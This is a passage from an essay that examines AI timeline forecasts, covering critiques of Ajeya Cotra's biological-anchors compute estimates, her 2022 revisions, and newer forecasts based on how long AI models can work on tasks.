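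Yudkowsky suspected that the report's growth rates hadn't determined its date. He cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that people always predict strong AI about 30 years ahead, and noted that 2020 plus 30 is 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that people who used the same report had reached very different dates. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people with medians of 15 years or less. Cotra's own medians support his second point. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists them as 2040 with aggressive assumptions, 2050 with her best guesses and 2090 with conservative ones. But a range that wide also leaves a lot of room for a user's sense of what sounds reasonable to influence the date.

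### Whether the compute requirement was wrong

A critic replied to Alexander in 2026, arguing that he had excused a serious error in the most important part of Cotra's forecast, the estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs. The critic considered this estimate harder to make than extending trends in spending and chip prices.

The critic's main argument is that rough estimates in general depend on each guess being roughly right. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, so the product will typically be off by a factor of between four and five, which is often good enough. But one meaningless number can ruin the product.

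Combining several anchors doesn't fix this. Averaging helps when each method is a noisy measurement of the same thing or describes a real possibility, but not when the process that produced the methods is disconnected from the subject. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. The computation inside individual worms seems to have very little to do with how human intelligence evolved, so the critic took its inclusion in the report as a reason to distrust the other anchors too.

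Alexander said that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that learns from tasks of hours to days would barely change the date. If he is right, the lifetime anchor also had almost no effect on the 2050 median, so an error in that median is weak evidence about the lifetime hypothesis.

The critic has shown that nobody had good grounds for the compute requirement, but not that it was wrong, because nobody has yet trained a transformative model and measured the compute it took. The arrival of transformative AI in 2030 wouldn't settle the matter either, because an accurate date is weak evidence for the requirement when compute grows quickly. At 10.7-fold growth a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only about a year, and a thousandfold overestimate moves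 it by only three.

Unlike Alexander, the critic counted reasoning models as the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. The critic argued that they brought large gains without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute, while Cotra's model relied on the old relationship between compute and ability. One reader defended Cotra by arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace bigger training runs. That limit may not hold for long, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

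### Cotra's revisions

By 2022, well before Alexander's retrospective, Cotra had moved her median estimate for transformative AI to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that her probability now rose from 10% to 60% between about 2026 and 2050, rather than between 2032 and 2064 as she had previously estimated.

Her most important reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI made the field ten times as fast, the work would take one year.

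She also stopped thinking that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. A model that programs well, using methods close to those in its training data, might speed up AI research long before that. This made training on short tasks more plausible, and she gave significant weight to about the compute needed to scale a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Her short-horizon hypothesis had assumed an average of about 32 seconds of experience per lesson. A language model needs about one second, which would lower that hypothesis's median from 10^31 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

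The largest runs of 2026, at about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020-equivalent terms, already exceed the amount she added in 2022. One or two runs just above the middle of a wide distribution don't refute this part of her forecast, but training runs are beginning to test it as they have tested the lifetime hypothesis.

She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. She expected profitable AI products to attract more research investment, which would speed up progress in chips and algorithms.

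The list doesn't include a higher starting rate of algorithmic progress, the number Alexander later blamed. A reader asked Cotra whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since others now estimated a doubling every year. So she had moved her date by a decade mainly for other reasons. Alexander's explanation that one bad parameter ruined a good model looks too simple, because several separate changes could each have brought the date forward by years.

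Cotra acknowledged that she had a reason to change her mind slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. She also acknowledged pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends expected AI soon and she constantly heard that her dates were too late, but hardly ever that they were too early.

In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year, with no people needed to come up with ideas or carry them out. Other forecasters told her this was rather high. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, she wrote that 10% seemed about right again. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than by the end of 2026, because models still lacked research judgement and creativity. She based this on what models could do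 and did not mention the brain.

### Better models and a brain's worth of compute

People who forecast from compute usually rely on two claims that have fared very differently. One is that more compute predictably improves models. The other is that AI becomes transformative when training compute reaches roughly a total derived from biology.

The record supports the first claim well. In 2020, Cotra estimated an 80% chance that the methods of the time would produce a transformative model given enough compute and data. Two years later she noted that deep learning could have stalled but hadn't. Alexander wrote in 2026 that the scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to a model's errors, had mostly held. But they are little help in predicting the effect of a new kind of training, such as reinforcement learning.

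The second claim lacks similar support. Developers have trained models at every scale from 10^22 to about 10^27 FLOP, which covers the range of lifetime totals from Carlsmith's main estimates, and nothing unusual happened as they passed any of those totals. The clearest recent change in the pace of progress, in late 2024, came from a new training method. Smooth improvement is also a reason to doubt that a special total exists, because a model trained on twice the lifetime figure is only a little better than one trained on half of it.

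A formula that relates compute to errors doesn't show how good a model has to be to transform an economy, so a forecaster has to choose a point on the curve to get a date. Cotra chose hers by looking at brains, but someone who guessed 10^35 FLOP without considering biology would get nearly the same date.

The best case for using brains anyway rests on comparisons like Christiano's between human inventions and their natural counterparts. If inventions fall short of nature by a fairly regular factor, AI might too. One participant in the 2025 discussion defended biological anchors as flawed but better than the alternatives for predicting AI, but admitted that only a short document supported the comparison with inventions. The participant suggested comparing many more inventions, repeating the comparison for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap is stable, and explaining why the gap should apply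 to a network's size instead of its total training compute. Without results like these, forecasters can use the brain to guess how much compute is required, but it gives them little evidence for any particular guess.

### Forecasting without a brain figure

Open Philanthropy also published a forecast based on "semi-informative priors", which estimates AI's chances from how often other long research efforts succeed. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives its results as 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. If most current forecasters are right, this forecast did much worse than Cotra's method.

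Forecasts from task length have become the main alternative to forecasts from compute. They start with the length of the longest tasks that models can do and use its doubling time to estimate when it will reach a level at which something important should happen. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days and projected that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability around 2029. It suggested that AI research might speed up substantially around then.

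Four years is 8.6 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, they would take about two years and seven months, which brings the date forward to early 2028. METR used harder tasks and a 50% success rate, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the date depends heavily on which part of the trend a forecaster extends.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR results. A few months earlier, changes to the group's model had shifted its median for full coding automation by three to five years. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of the change in the group's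 views to these modelling improvements than to new evidence, so a forecast that doesn't use the brain as a reference point still depends on its author's assumptions.

Task-length forecasts also need a threshold that nobody has observed. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously once it could do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months, though Alexander warns that task lengths on METR's graph may not carry over to real work. But the range of plausible thresholds is much narrower than for compute. Going from two weeks of work to three months takes fewer than three doublings, or about nine months at METR's latest rate. Cotra's medians ran from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP, a range that would take almost 14 years to cross even if effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year.

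Task length is also more closely related than training compute to whether AI is transformative. If models finish month-long projects and research doesn't speed up, forecasters will know that the task-length threshold was wrong. By contrast, when PaLM passed 10^24 FLOP, a defender of the lifetime hypothesis could say that the compute requirement was probably higher, and repeat this at 10^25 and 10^26.

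Even so, task-length forecasts depend partly on compute. The tasks AI can complete have grown longer during years when companies were buying far more chips, and Redwood Research warned that this growth would probably slow towards the end of its four-year forecast. To predict what happens then, a forecaster has to work out how much of the trend came from compute and how much from better methods. Models like Davidson's are still useful for that, even without the assumption that the brain's total compute is the target.
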